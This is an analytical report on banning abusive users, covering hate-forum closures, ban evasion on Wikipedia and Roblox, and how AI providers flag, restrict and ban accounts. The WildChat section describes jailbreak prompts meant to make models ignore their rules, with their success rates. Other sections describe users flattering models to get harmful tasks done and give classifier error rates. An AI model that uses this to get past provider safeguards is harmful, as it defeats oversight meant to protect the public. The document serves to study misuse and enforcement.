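A campaign against one hate forum cut its traffic, posts and active users by about half. HackerNoon's *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities* describes several weeks of outages, during which some activity moved to the messaging app Telegram and to the forum's older web addresses. Users then returned to the main address. Around 87% of the casual users left, compared with half of the core members. The disruption also attracted newcomers, who grew more toxic in their first weeks.

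The type of community may matter too. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared users of two forums that Reddit had closed, r/fatpeoplehate and r/GreatAwakening, which was devoted to QAnon. The QAnon community held together better after the closures. Shared beliefs may give people a stronger reason to regroup than a shared enjoyment of cruel jokes.

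All these studies miss people who moved where researchers can't observe them. Many banned users go to Telegram, where much of the conversation is private. Others change their names, and nobody can then link their old and new accounts. Some people use mainstream and fringe sites at the same time and can bring hostility from one to the other. The problem has worsened since platforms began restricting researchers' access to data, which Cerulli and colleagues call a clear obstacle to studying online spaces. No study here measured harassment by phone or in person, so people who stopped posting abuse may have continued to harass others in those ways.

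### What a banned user loses

Bans seem to work best on people who need an audience. An influencer who loses an account also loses its followers, and has to persuade them to move to a site that many of them don't use. The fall in Google searches suggests that most don't move. According to Jhaver and colleagues, Twitter quickly banned any new account that a banned influencer opened under their real name. An account under a false name would be less likely to be banned, but followers wouldn't recognise it, so the influencer couldn't rely on their existing reputation.

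Members of a closed forum keep their accounts but lose a place where others share their views. Rebuilding it is hard if the platform watches for replacements. After closing r/fatpeoplehate, Reddit also closed copycats such as r/fatpeoplehate2 before they could grow, and others died out within weeks. Chandrasekharan and colleagues heard that moderators elsewhere on Reddit had become stricter for fear that their own forums would be closed next. They might therefore remove hateful posts that members of the old forum would have praised.

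The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect, because none of these studies changed only the size of a user's audience. Cima and colleagues also found that users who stayed on Reddit after the 2020 closures did not become steadily less toxic over the next seven months, even though toxic comments earned them no extra approval there. This counts against the idea that abusive users mainly want approval. Some may enjoy upsetting others even without it.

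An anonymous user who sends threats from an account with no followers therefore has much less to lose from a ban than Alex Jones did. So does someone who misuses an AI model in private and may be able to switch to another provider.

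## How often do banned users return under new accounts?

Many banned users return under new accounts, but researchers have no good estimate of what share. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, note that the effects of account bans are hard to evaluate because people can easily open new accounts. They avoided this problem by studying the forums that Reddit closed in June 2020, whose members kept their accounts. Researchers who study ordinary account bans have to rely on indirect evidence.

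### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how well people can cooperate when anyone can get a new name for free. One example is a woman who told invented stories about her suffering to an online support group for people with eating disorders. When the members found out, she moved to another group and started again.

The argument uses a simple game. In each round, everyone meets a random partner and chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. If only one of them cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can look up the past choices made under any name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

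1. If players can't change their names, a mild rule is enough to keep them honest. Everyone cooperates, except with people who broke the rule in the previous round. Cheating gains a player 1 point now and costs 2 in the next round, so it doesn't pay unless the player is likely to leave first.
2. If new names are free, a cheat can take the extra point, drop the name and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. Cheating now pays every time, and the rule collapses.
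3. Players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. That would deter cheats, but a single malicious player, or someone who pressed the wrong key, could end cooperation for the whole group.
4. The workable solution is to treat newcomers worse than established players. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. Someone who cheats and changes names has to pay again.

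Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round. A player who cheats and then changes names gains 1 point, and has a 90% chance of still being there as a newcomer in the next round. In a round with dues, being a newcomer lowers a player's score by an average of 1.9 points. Nine times out of ten, the newcomer's partner is an established player, whose cheating lowers the newcomer's score by 2 points. Otherwise the partner is another newcomer, and the player misses the 1 extra point that an established player would have gained by cheating that partner. To make cheating unprofitable, established players need to collect dues in at least 1 / (0.9 × 1.9), or 58%, of rounds. This lowers the group's average score by about 5%.

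Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than taking points from newcomers. Established players have to be so much better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start again, and this is the least wasteful way to create that gap. Honest newcomers lose points too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

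Real communities also place burdens on newcomers. In the 1990s, people who traded cards for the game Magic online expected traders without a reputation to send their cards first. Some Reddit forums don't let people post until they have been members for a set number of days. The removal messages that Zhou and colleagues studied suggest that such rules affect a great many newcomers.

A community can also charge an entry fee, but it is hard to set one that works for both rich and poor players. Suppose that, in the same game, money matters a hundred times less to a rich player than to a poor one. A fee high enough to stop the rich player from cheating and re-entering would cost the poor player the equivalent of more than 100 points. An honest player earns about 10 points in total before leaving, so the poor player would never join. A slow registration process would also discourage cheats from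 returning, but it wastes everyone's time.

The game assumes that people want what established members have. That is true of eBay sellers, but less true of someone who just wants to insult strangers, since they can do that from their first post. Dues will deter that person only if they limit what newcomers can do, as a waiting period does.

### Returning users on Wikipedia

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) describe *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* as the first data-driven study of people who return after a ban. They started with Wikipedia's records, as of March 10, 2021, of people and organisations that moderators had caught running more than one account. After merging overlapping cases, they had 18,707 groups of accounts, each run by one person or organisation. In these groups they found 32,661 pairs of accounts in which someone had opened the second after moderators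 banned the first. They studied only the first pair in each group to avoid counting anyone repeatedly, which left 8,551 pairs.

That is an average of 3.8 pairs for each person who returned, although a few very persistent people may account for many of the pairs. Half of the 8,551 new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban. They typically stayed active for 3.5 days and made six edits, compared with 18 days and 15 edits for the banned accounts. Still, 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the ones they replaced.

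None of this shows how many banned people return. The data cover only people who came back, offended again and were caught by moderators again. Leaving out people who returned and behaved well also makes the new accounts look shorter-lived than they are, because an account that never caused trouble could have lasted for years.

The study's other figures don't provide a reliable return rate either. The researchers compared the 8,551 returning users with 55,027 banned accounts that had no known successor, which they selected by filtering a list of nearly 1.4 million banned accounts. Returning users make up 13% of the two groups combined, but that share depends on the filters.

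The study is more informative about who returns. Before the ban, the returning users had typically edited seven pages over 18 days. The other banned accounts had typically edited one page and lasted four hours, so many of them probably belonged to casual vandals. The returning users also swore less. People with the strongest ties to Wikipedia seem to be the most likely to come back, as Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found with temporary blocks.

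A model using this kind of information predicted, with an AUC of 0.78, which banned users would return. Editing history alone gave an AUC of 0.72, and language use alone gave 0.56, little better than guessing. Without a base rate, moderators can't convert an AUC into the chance that a particular user will return. Some users the researchers counted as staying away may also have returned unnoticed.

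The AUC may also be imprecise, because the test set may have included only about 21 returning users. The paper reports a test set of 2,555 accounts, with 120 non-returning users for every returning one. This is inconsistent with the paper's description of the test data, which should have included a fifth of the returning users, or about 1,710.

### Recognising a new account

A second model was designed to recognise returning users after three edits by comparing the new account's activity with that of a banned account. It had an AUC of 0.85 at telling real pairs from pairs in which the new account belonged to a well-behaved newcomer. Matching was easier once moderators had caught the new account misbehaving. A model ranked the right banned account in its top five, out of about 50, 99% of the time.

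These results probably overstate how well the models would work in practice. Moderators had already linked every pair of accounts in the data, presumably often because the two were alike. The models therefore learned from the returning users who are easiest to recognise, and would probably do worse on the others.

On a live site, a model would also have to compare each newcomer with many banned accounts. If it checks each newcomer against 1,000 banned accounts and wrongly reports a match in one comparison out of 1,000, it will match 63% of innocent newcomers to at least one banned account, assuming the errors are independent. Even to keep the error rate that low, a model with an AUC of 0.85 would have to miss about 95% of returning users, assuming the scores for matching and non-matching pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

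An attempt to identify extremists on Twitter also produced many false alarms. Klausen, Marks and Zaman (2016), in *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks*, collected data in June 2015 on 646,961 accounts with links to supporters of Islamic State (ISIS). Twitter had suspended 5.4% of them by late September. The researchers built a model to predict these suspensions without reading any tweets, so that it would also work on accounts that hadn't posted yet. It caught about 60% of the suspended accounts but also flagged 10% of the others, so only about a quarter of the accounts it flagged had been suspended. Some of the rest clearly belonged to ISIS supporters whom Twitter had missed, but many belonged to researchers or the media, or were hard to classify.

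A platform that acted on such flags automatically would heavily penalise honest newcomers. Niverthi and colleagues recommend using their tools only in egregious cases and only to support human moderators, who shouldn't penalise anyone on suspicion alone.

### Spare accounts on Roblox

In the Roblox trials, even after the shorter suspension had ended and only the longer one was in force, the longer one reduced reoffending by just 33% and 26%, not 100%. Gleason and colleagues attribute this to users switching to other accounts. They could detect the switching because Roblox links accounts that appear to belong to the same person, and they counted violations on all of them.

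This doesn't mean that two-thirds of suspended users switched accounts. Suppose 60 of 1,000 users with a one-hour suspension reoffend within a day, compared with 40 of 1,000 with a one-day suspension. That is a drop of one-third, but the 40 who reoffended while suspended are only 4% of their group. The true share of users who switched could be much higher than 4%, because some may have behaved well on their other account or used one that Roblox hadn't linked to them. It could also be slightly lower, if Roblox penalised some of the 40 late for things they did before the suspension.

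Activity data from the second trial suggest that switching to spare accounts was common. Users with a one-day suspension were active on 12.4 days on average. The trial lasted 26 days and many users joined partway through, so they were active on at least about half of the days available to them. Users with a three-day suspension lost access for two more days, so they should have averaged about one fewer active day, but they averaged only 0.2 fewer. Some may have compensated by playing on days when they would normally have been offline, but spare accounts probably explain much of the difference.

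Roblox is a poor guide to how often people return after a permanent ban. Many players of online games already have several accounts, which makes switching easier than on a service where people have only one. Some may have been able to switch only because Roblox suspended a single account and left their others open, including ones it could link. But someone with a three-day suspension can wait, while someone with a permanent ban has to open a new account or leave.

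### What people lose with their old name

A person who changes names gets rid of a bad record but also loses any good reputation and followers. Klausen and colleagues saw many ISIS supporters open new Twitter accounts after a suspension. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (2016) found that English-speaking supporters who did this repeatedly suffered "devastating reductions" in their follower counts. The average supporter had only 300 to 400 followers to begin with.

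*Resurgent Insurgents* (2016), by contrast, found that jihadists quickly returned to Twitter under new accounts and that suspensions disrupted them less than earlier research had suggested. Both studies could be right if people who return never regain most of their followers but soon reconnect with a few close contacts who already trust them. Suspensions would then do more to limit propaganda aimed at strangers than to break up a committed group.

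Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no evidence that members of the forums Reddit closed in 2020 had recreated them elsewhere on the site.

### How many times will someone return?

According to a 2020 Reddit figure cited by Niverthi and colleagues, moderators identify only 10% of people who evade bans. The true share may be lower, because Reddit can count only the evaders it knows about.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a banned person opens a new account, and moderators have a probability r of recognising them immediately. If the moderators do, the person gives up for good. If not, the person uses the account until moderators ban it for a new offence, and then tries again. The chance of at least one successful return is 1 − r, the chance of at least two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of successful returns is the sum of these chances:

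(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

The middle column of the table shows the result. The last column assumes that people have only a 50% chance of trying again after each ban, including the first. The expected number is then s / (1 − s), where s = 0.5 × (1 − r).

| Chance of recognition | Returns if the person always tries again | Returns if the person tries again half the time |
|---|---|---|
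| 10% | 9 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A ban can therefore work quite well on people who are easily discouraged, even when moderators are bad at recognising them. For determined people, improving detection helps most when detection is poor. Raising the chance of recognition from 10% to 20% reduces each person's expected number of returns from nine to four, while raising it from 80% to 90% prevents only about one return for every seven people.

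The model assumes that the chance of recognition is the same for everyone and on every attempt. If it varies between people, the average can be misleading. Suppose moderators have a 90% chance of recognising each person in one half of the determined returning users, and a 10% chance for each person in the other half. The average chance is 50%, but the expected number of returns is 4.6 per person, compared with one if everyone had a 50% chance. Almost all of those returns are by the people who are hard to recognise.

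The model also assumes that people give up once moderators recognise them. Some never give up, and moderators can then only shorten how long each new account lasts. If each account lasted three and a half days, the median on Wikipedia, nine successful returns would give someone about a month of extra access.

### What platforms could count

Platforms could help by publishing figures on ban evasion, but a simple count would be hard to interpret. Reddit's summary of its transparency report for July to December 2025 gives the number of removed or deleted posts and comments (154 million), but not the number of people who returned after a ban. If a platform reported removing 10,000 returning users' accounts in a month, it might have caught 90% of about 11,000 such accounts, or 10% of 100,000. If the number doubled the next month, more people might be returning, or the platform might have become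 better at recognising them.

A more useful measure would be the share of users banned in a given month who opened another account within 90 days, whether or not they broke the rules again. The platform would still miss accounts it couldn't link to a banned user, but investigators could estimate how many by closely examining a random sample of new accounts.

Figures on how often banned users return would show whether AI is making the problem worse. In 2026, Reddit explicitly banned creating accounts by automated or "agentic" means, such as using AI to open dozens or hundreds of them. The time it takes to register by hand is a small deterrent to opening new accounts, and automation removes it.

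## What sanctions do AI services apply to accounts?

People who lose an AI account may be able to open another, as banned users do on Reddit and Wikipedia. AI providers still ban accounts in large numbers, but they also have milder penalties that a forum can't use, such as answering a suspicious user's requests with a weaker model. Almost everything outsiders know about these penalties comes from the providers' own policies and help pages, which list the penalties a company may apply but rarely include how often it applies them.

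### From a flag to a penalty

Software finds most misuse because other users can't see private conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the process for Codex, a tool that writes and runs code. A fast classifier first checks whether a prompt or response is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second AI model sorts it by risk. The categories range from legitimate work that could also help an attacker, to advanced techniques for exploiting software flaws, to plainly harmful acts such as stealing passwords.

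OpenAI uses strikes to track each account's risk over time. Flagged sessions get further automated analysis and, in some high-risk cases, human review. The company weighs how much harm the activity could do and what the user seems to intend. It may then warn the user, restrict access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

Many of the flags are wrong, so they need further review before they lead to a ban. OpenAI tested the second model on deliberately difficult cases, and it caught 78% of the risky prompts and 89% of the risky responses. But only 37% of the prompts and 24% of the responses it flagged were as risky as it had judged. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss as few dangerous requests as possible. The figures could be better or worse on everyday traffic, which has fewer borderline cases but also far fewer attackers.

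Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains how the company, which makes the Claude models, summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. This can expose, for example, an automated propaganda campaign in which each request looks harmless by itself.

### When an app's user breaks the rules

Many people use AI models through another company's app, which sends their requests to the model's provider over a connection called an API. Suppose a tutoring app has 50,000 users and one of them asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Every user's requests come from the app's account, so the provider can't tell which user asked.

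A safety identifier, a fixed code that the app attaches to each user's requests, solves this problem. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises apps to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which converts it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then link one person's requests without learning who the person is. The company recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Anthropic also accepts optional hashed user codes, and advises its API customers to warn, slow down or suspend repeat violators themselves.

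OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out what happens after suspicious requests about biology or chemistry, for GPT-5 and later models. If the app provides identifiers, OpenAI can act against one person:

1. It may delay the response while it runs more checks. If the response fails them, the user sees none of it.
2. If OpenAI is highly confident that the user broke the rules, it blocks the identifier from its models. It currently has no way to unblock one.

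OpenAI also keeps track of the organisation that runs the app. If the organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. Providing identifiers makes this less likely, but the organisation can still lose access if several users repeatedly commit violations.

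The block on an identifier is permanent, but it applies only to a code that the app created, so OpenAI asks its customers to stop blocked users from opening a new account in the app. How well the sanction works depends on whether these companies can recognise returning users, and they may have little experience of ban evasion.

The rules for cybersecurity are milder. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as they stood in November 2026, suspicious activity above a threshold leads to a temporary loss of access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. If the app provides user identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, the whole organisation may lose access, so one person's activity could shut out the tutoring app's other 49,999 users. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can contact support to regain access before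 the seven-day period ends.

For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep, it also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may flag legitimate security research. That may be one reason the penalty is temporary.

### Warnings and closures on ChatGPT

OpenAI's sanctions for people who use ChatGPT directly escalate much like a social network's. OpenAI may warn a user over harmful content, harassment, spam or phishing. It may also warn a user for trying to get around a model's safeguards, so probing can count as a violation whatever the user's motive. A warning doesn't restrict the account by itself, but further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent closure. Some warnings set a deadline for fixing the problem.

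A safety suspension temporarily removes access to an account, and OpenAI has separate guidance on suspensions related to violence and to child sexual abuse material. An account can be closed for repeated misuse or for violations such as fraud, facilitating violence or exploiting children. Discussing a sensitive topic isn't enough by itself to close an account permanently.

ChangeMyView has a three-removal limit, but OpenAI's guidance doesn't specify how many warnings lead to account closure. A fixed limit is easier to understand and may seem fairer, but people who probe a model would then know how many attempts they have left.

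OpenAI lets users appeal against warnings, suspensions and closures, normally through a link in the email that announced the penalty. If a suspension and another penalty are announced in separate emails, the user has to use the link for the decision they want reviewed. Human reviewers may have looked at the case before the penalty. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, with limited access to users' information.

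### What Anthropic does before a ban

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For API customers, the warnings depend on the amount of violating activity across the whole account, so a large customer may receive a warning because of violations by several unconnected users.

Anthropic can also change how Claude responds without closing the account. If a classifier detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the answer. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in tests that the tool could help people produce and spread spam, so it added an option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Social networks do something similar when they take away a user's access to live streaming.

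In more serious cases, Anthropic suspends or terminates access. It can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even if some members' accounts are in good standing. Those members can ask for a review. Banned users can still log in to appeal or delete their account. They can usually export their data, although the violation may limit which data they can export.

### Eleven million bans

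Anthropic's transparency reports give the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals for each half-year. The table combines the February 2025 figures with updates from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
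| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen as much. The reports don't give the total number of accounts, so some of the rise could come from growth in users. One person can also lose several accounts.

The counts also combine bans made for very different reasons. The reasons Anthropic lists include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from a place where it doesn't offer Claude. Another of its help pages adds use by people under 18. A student who signs up from an unsupported country to get help with an essay may therefore count the same as someone who uses Claude to attack a hospital's computers.

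Anthropic has also changed how it describes the counts. In 2025, it mentioned only violations of its usage policy, and in 2026 it added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. If it began counting more kinds of ban, the early and late figures aren't comparable, but it may only have described the same count more fully.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse or exploitation to NCMEC, the American centre that collects them. Even if every report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only about 0.13% of the total. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law, in the EU, from May to December 2025, so it can't explain the rest.

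### Why few reversals don't prove few errors

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about 0.4% as many bans as it issued. The share of bans that were mistaken could be higher, because there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans and some wrongly banned users may not have appealed. Some may have thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble, especially as Anthropic warns of slow replies, while others may have opened a new account or switched to another provider. Some appeals may also have been undecided when the period ended.

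The number of mistaken bans could therefore be much higher than 42,000. If one wrongly banned user in five appealed and all their appeals succeeded, there were 210,000 mistaken bans. If people who appealed were no more likely to be innocent than other banned users, and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, about 11% of all bans were mistaken, or 1.2 million. That figure is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But reviewers could have rejected some valid appeals, which would raise the number.

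The share of successful appeals against Anthropic's bans rose from 3% to 11% in half a year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. A different mix of bans could also explain the rise. For example, more appeals might succeed if more bans were for being underage, because users may find it easier to prove their age than their intentions.

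Companies can also correct mistakes without an appeal. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* refers to a mass suspension of accounts on July 5, 2026 that the company reported as resolved. A count of successful appeals would not include accounts that a provider restores all at once.

Services could measure errors better by having people who didn't make the original decision review a random sample of bans, including those that weren't appealed. Publishing the results separately for bans for misuse, location and age would show whether errors are concentrated in one type.

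### How Google and Microsoft monitor abuse

Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers developers who use its Gemini models through an API. Software scans for violations, and a human reviewer may examine a project that is consistently suspicious. Google keeps prompts and responses for 55 days for this monitoring. It may first email the developer to ask about the project, then limit or suspend access. As a last resort, for serious violations, it may permanently close access to the API and to other Google services.

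Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's Google account as well as on their access to Google's AI products. For many people, that account holds years of email and photos that they can't recover by registering again. Fear of losing it could be a strong deterrent, even for someone without an online audience.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service, scores patterns of use. The score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content, and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to make a model ignore its rules). By default, an AI model reviews the flagged material, and employees may step in when the automated result is too uncertain. Microsoft then emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. A customer's record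 affects the penalty, and customers whose abuse is severe or recurring may also lose the chance to respond.

Powell (2025), an Azure customer asking for help, posted an enforcement notice on September 26, 2025, in *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*. The notice listed three possible penalties: slower service with 24 hours to fix the problem, suspension of all models under one of the customer's Azure resources, or suspension of all models under the whole subscription. Powell's company was in the 24-hour period and didn't know which prompt had caused the problem. On October 8, a moderator reported that Microsoft would restore the service the next day. Among other things, the moderator advised the company to stop asking the model to explain its reasoning, which providers may treat as an attempt to copy the model, so an ordinary instruction may have set off the penalty.

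Microsoft also offers businesses a report on which of their users may be abusive, as long as the businesses attach a user code to each request. The businesses then decide what to do about those users, whereas OpenAI itself can block an identifier.

Microsoft and Google both exempt some customers from human review. Microsoft exempts approved customers with highly sensitive data, and acknowledges that this may make its abuse detection less accurate. By default, Google does not log or review prompts for abuse if a cloud customer has a type of contract called a Master Agreement. But for some of the most capable outside models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the model's provider approves an exemption. A customer's record therefore depends partly on its contract and choice of model.

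### Weaker models and closer checks

Switching a user to a weaker model isn't always a penalty. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that classifiers check every request to the company's most capable public models. If they block a request, such as one about virology, a less capable model usually answers instead. The user sees a notice and can switch back at any time. The first switch can happen to any user, whatever their record.

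Treating these switches as strikes would have been very unfair to biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered the danger of a biological weapon too great. In August 2026 it introduced a more precise classifier, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Most of the earlier switches therefore came from the classifier's breadth and gave Anthropic very little information about the people asking.

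Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those about biology and those that seem intended to copy the model. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge works like a small fine for each failed attempt. A curious user would hardly notice it, but it would add up for someone making thousands of attempts.

Other restrictions depend on what a user did earlier. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide, Vaughan (2026) explains that OpenAI could send all of an account's Codex requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 after repeated flags. The restriction ended when it expired or when the user qualified for a programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI warns vetted users that it may still block, slow down or redirect some of their requests.

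With the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI introduced extra checks for accounts that have recently made many potentially risky requests about biology or cybersecurity. The checks can apply to everything the account sends to certain models, so even unrelated requests may take longer. Activity in either ChatGPT or Codex can lead to checks in both. The checks are temporary, but new risky activity can extend them. Users can choose a faster, weaker model that doesn't have the extra checks. OpenAI says that a notice about the checks doesn't mean it has found a violation.

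Similarly, Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules, then remove these "enhanced safety filters" after a period with few or no violations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also mentions using "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests on two newer models, but doesn't specify whether those signals include past violations.

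Evidence from Reddit gives some support for making detection more sensitive for repeat violators, since a flagged comment there was much more likely to be toxic if the account had a record. But more sensitive filters also produce more false alarms, which can keep a harmless user under restriction. Suppose a security engineer sends 50 legitimate requests a week, and the normal filter wrongly flags 1% of them while the enhanced one flags 4%. The provider removes the enhanced filter after one week without a flag. If the errors are independent, the engineer has a 61% chance of a week without a flag under the normal filter but only a 13% chance under the enhanced one. On average, the engineer would need nearly eight weeks to return to the normal filter.

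A provider could avoid this by using the normal filter to determine when the restriction ends and the enhanced filter to determine which answers to hold back. The engineer would then wait less than two weeks on average.

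## Does earlier misuse of an AI service predict later misuse?

Providers already use an account's record to decide how closely to check its next request, but no published study has measured how often people who misuse an AI service do it again. Outsiders also don't know what share of violating requests comes from repeat offenders. The available evidence comes mostly from studies designed to measure something else.

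### What chat logs show

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses. From April 2023 to May 2024, the researchers offered free access to the models to anyone who agreed to share their chats. At least one of two automated classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. Of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 89% were sexual, so the 10.5% figure is a poor measure of how many people use AI for fraud or cyberattacks.

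The researchers also searched for seven prompts, copied from the internet, that are meant to make a model ignore its rules. They found 9,845 uses from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the total. That is an average of at least 7.6 uses per address, although a few addresses may account for most of the uses.

People seem to reuse the prompts that work. The two prompts that failed most often, with success rates of 16% and 38%, had the fewest uses per address (4.4 and 4.9). The other five worked at least 60% of the time and had between 5.7 and 18.5 uses per address. Seven prompts are too few to establish a link. If there is one, repeat misuse depends partly on how good the model's safeguards are, and someone's record on a model with weak safeguards may be a poor guide to their behaviour on a model with stronger ones.

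These counts treat each address as one person, but people's addresses change and several people can share one. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a later, larger version of WildChat in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. After they removed addresses that looked shared, 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses remained. At least 62% of those addresses must have had only one conversation, so they have no later behaviour to predict.

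Researchers can build longer histories of individual users. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing, links conversations from different addresses when they seem to come from the same person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) covers 7,955 WildChat users and 139,535 sessions, but it examines how people phrase requests, not whether they break rules.

The best evidence on whether AI users change over time comes from Hicke and Tomlinson's main dataset, which covers about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Microsoft identified them by logins and cookies, which is more reliable than using addresses. Individuals hardly changed. For example, their messages became only 6 to 10% more complex, while differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes. Heavy users already behaved differently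 from light users early on. The user population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because newcomers used the service differently.

Hicke and Tomlinson measured habits such as using AI for work, which rarely lead to a refusal or a ban. They didn't measure misuse, but if it is as habitual as other uses of AI, early misuse should predict later misuse.

Researchers know even less about what people do after a refusal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in another public collection, LMSYS, and less than 1% in WildChat. Some users praised a model that hadn't refused, to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. WildChat contains 2.6 million exchanges, so even a 0.5% refusal rate would give researchers about 13,000 refusals. They could then check what each user asked next.

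Requests to an AI model are occasionally public, as on the social network X, where people can ask the chatbot Grok to alter someone's picture. *Grok’d*, by the research organisation CIR, covers 1,625 requests for abusive images from a single hour on January 7, 2026. It found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, but doesn't give an exact share. Six of the 20 most prolific accounts had joined in 2025, and several others were older. An hour is too short to distinguish habitual offenders from people who made many requests on one occasion. CIR also searched by keyword, so it will have missed some requests.

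Providers describe persistent offenders in their reports. According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI reported stopping people who seemed to be using several AI models for "recidivism, or repeated harmful activity". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that sophisticated and persistent attackers continuously test the company's safeguards, but it covers notable rather than typical cases. Such case studies can't show how many first-time offenders become persistent.

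### What a study of reoffending would need

A provider could take every account with a first confirmed violation in a given month and match each one with an equally active account that had none. It would then count violations in both groups over the next 90 days, including those on other accounts it could link to the same people.

Such a study could measure the risk of later misuse only among people who kept their accounts, because the provider would ban the worst offenders. A warning might also have changed how some of the remaining users behaved. To measure how well earlier misuse predicts later misuse without the effect of a warning, the provider would need some users whom it had flagged but not contacted, which is acceptable only for minor violations.

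As on a forum, reviewers who can't see users' records would have to judge the later conversations. A simple random sample would include too few cases of rare kinds of misuse. If one user in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one. The sample would need to include extra users with suspicious activity, and the analysis would need to correct for this. Results should also be reported separately for each type of misuse, since someone who writes forbidden erotica every week may never attempt fraud.

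### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the user seems, how much Claude contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could have done.

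Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so the result is zero if any one is missing. Adding them instead gives a score above zero to a beginner who accidentally creates a dangerous program, and to a criminal who has built malware but isn't known to have used it. The score measures how concerning a case is. The researchers stress that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't predict whether the user will reoffend.

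The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts for which they had enough detail, so a change in which cases Anthropic investigated thoroughly could also have affected the figures. They compared groups of accounts, so the rise doesn't show that any individual became more dangerous. New attackers may have differed from earlier ones, as new users did on Bing Copilot.

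Technical skill, number of techniques and choice of tools were poor guides to the risk score, although security teams have traditionally judged attackers by them. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar (0.27), and people had similar scores whether they used Claude through a chat window, an API or a coding tool.

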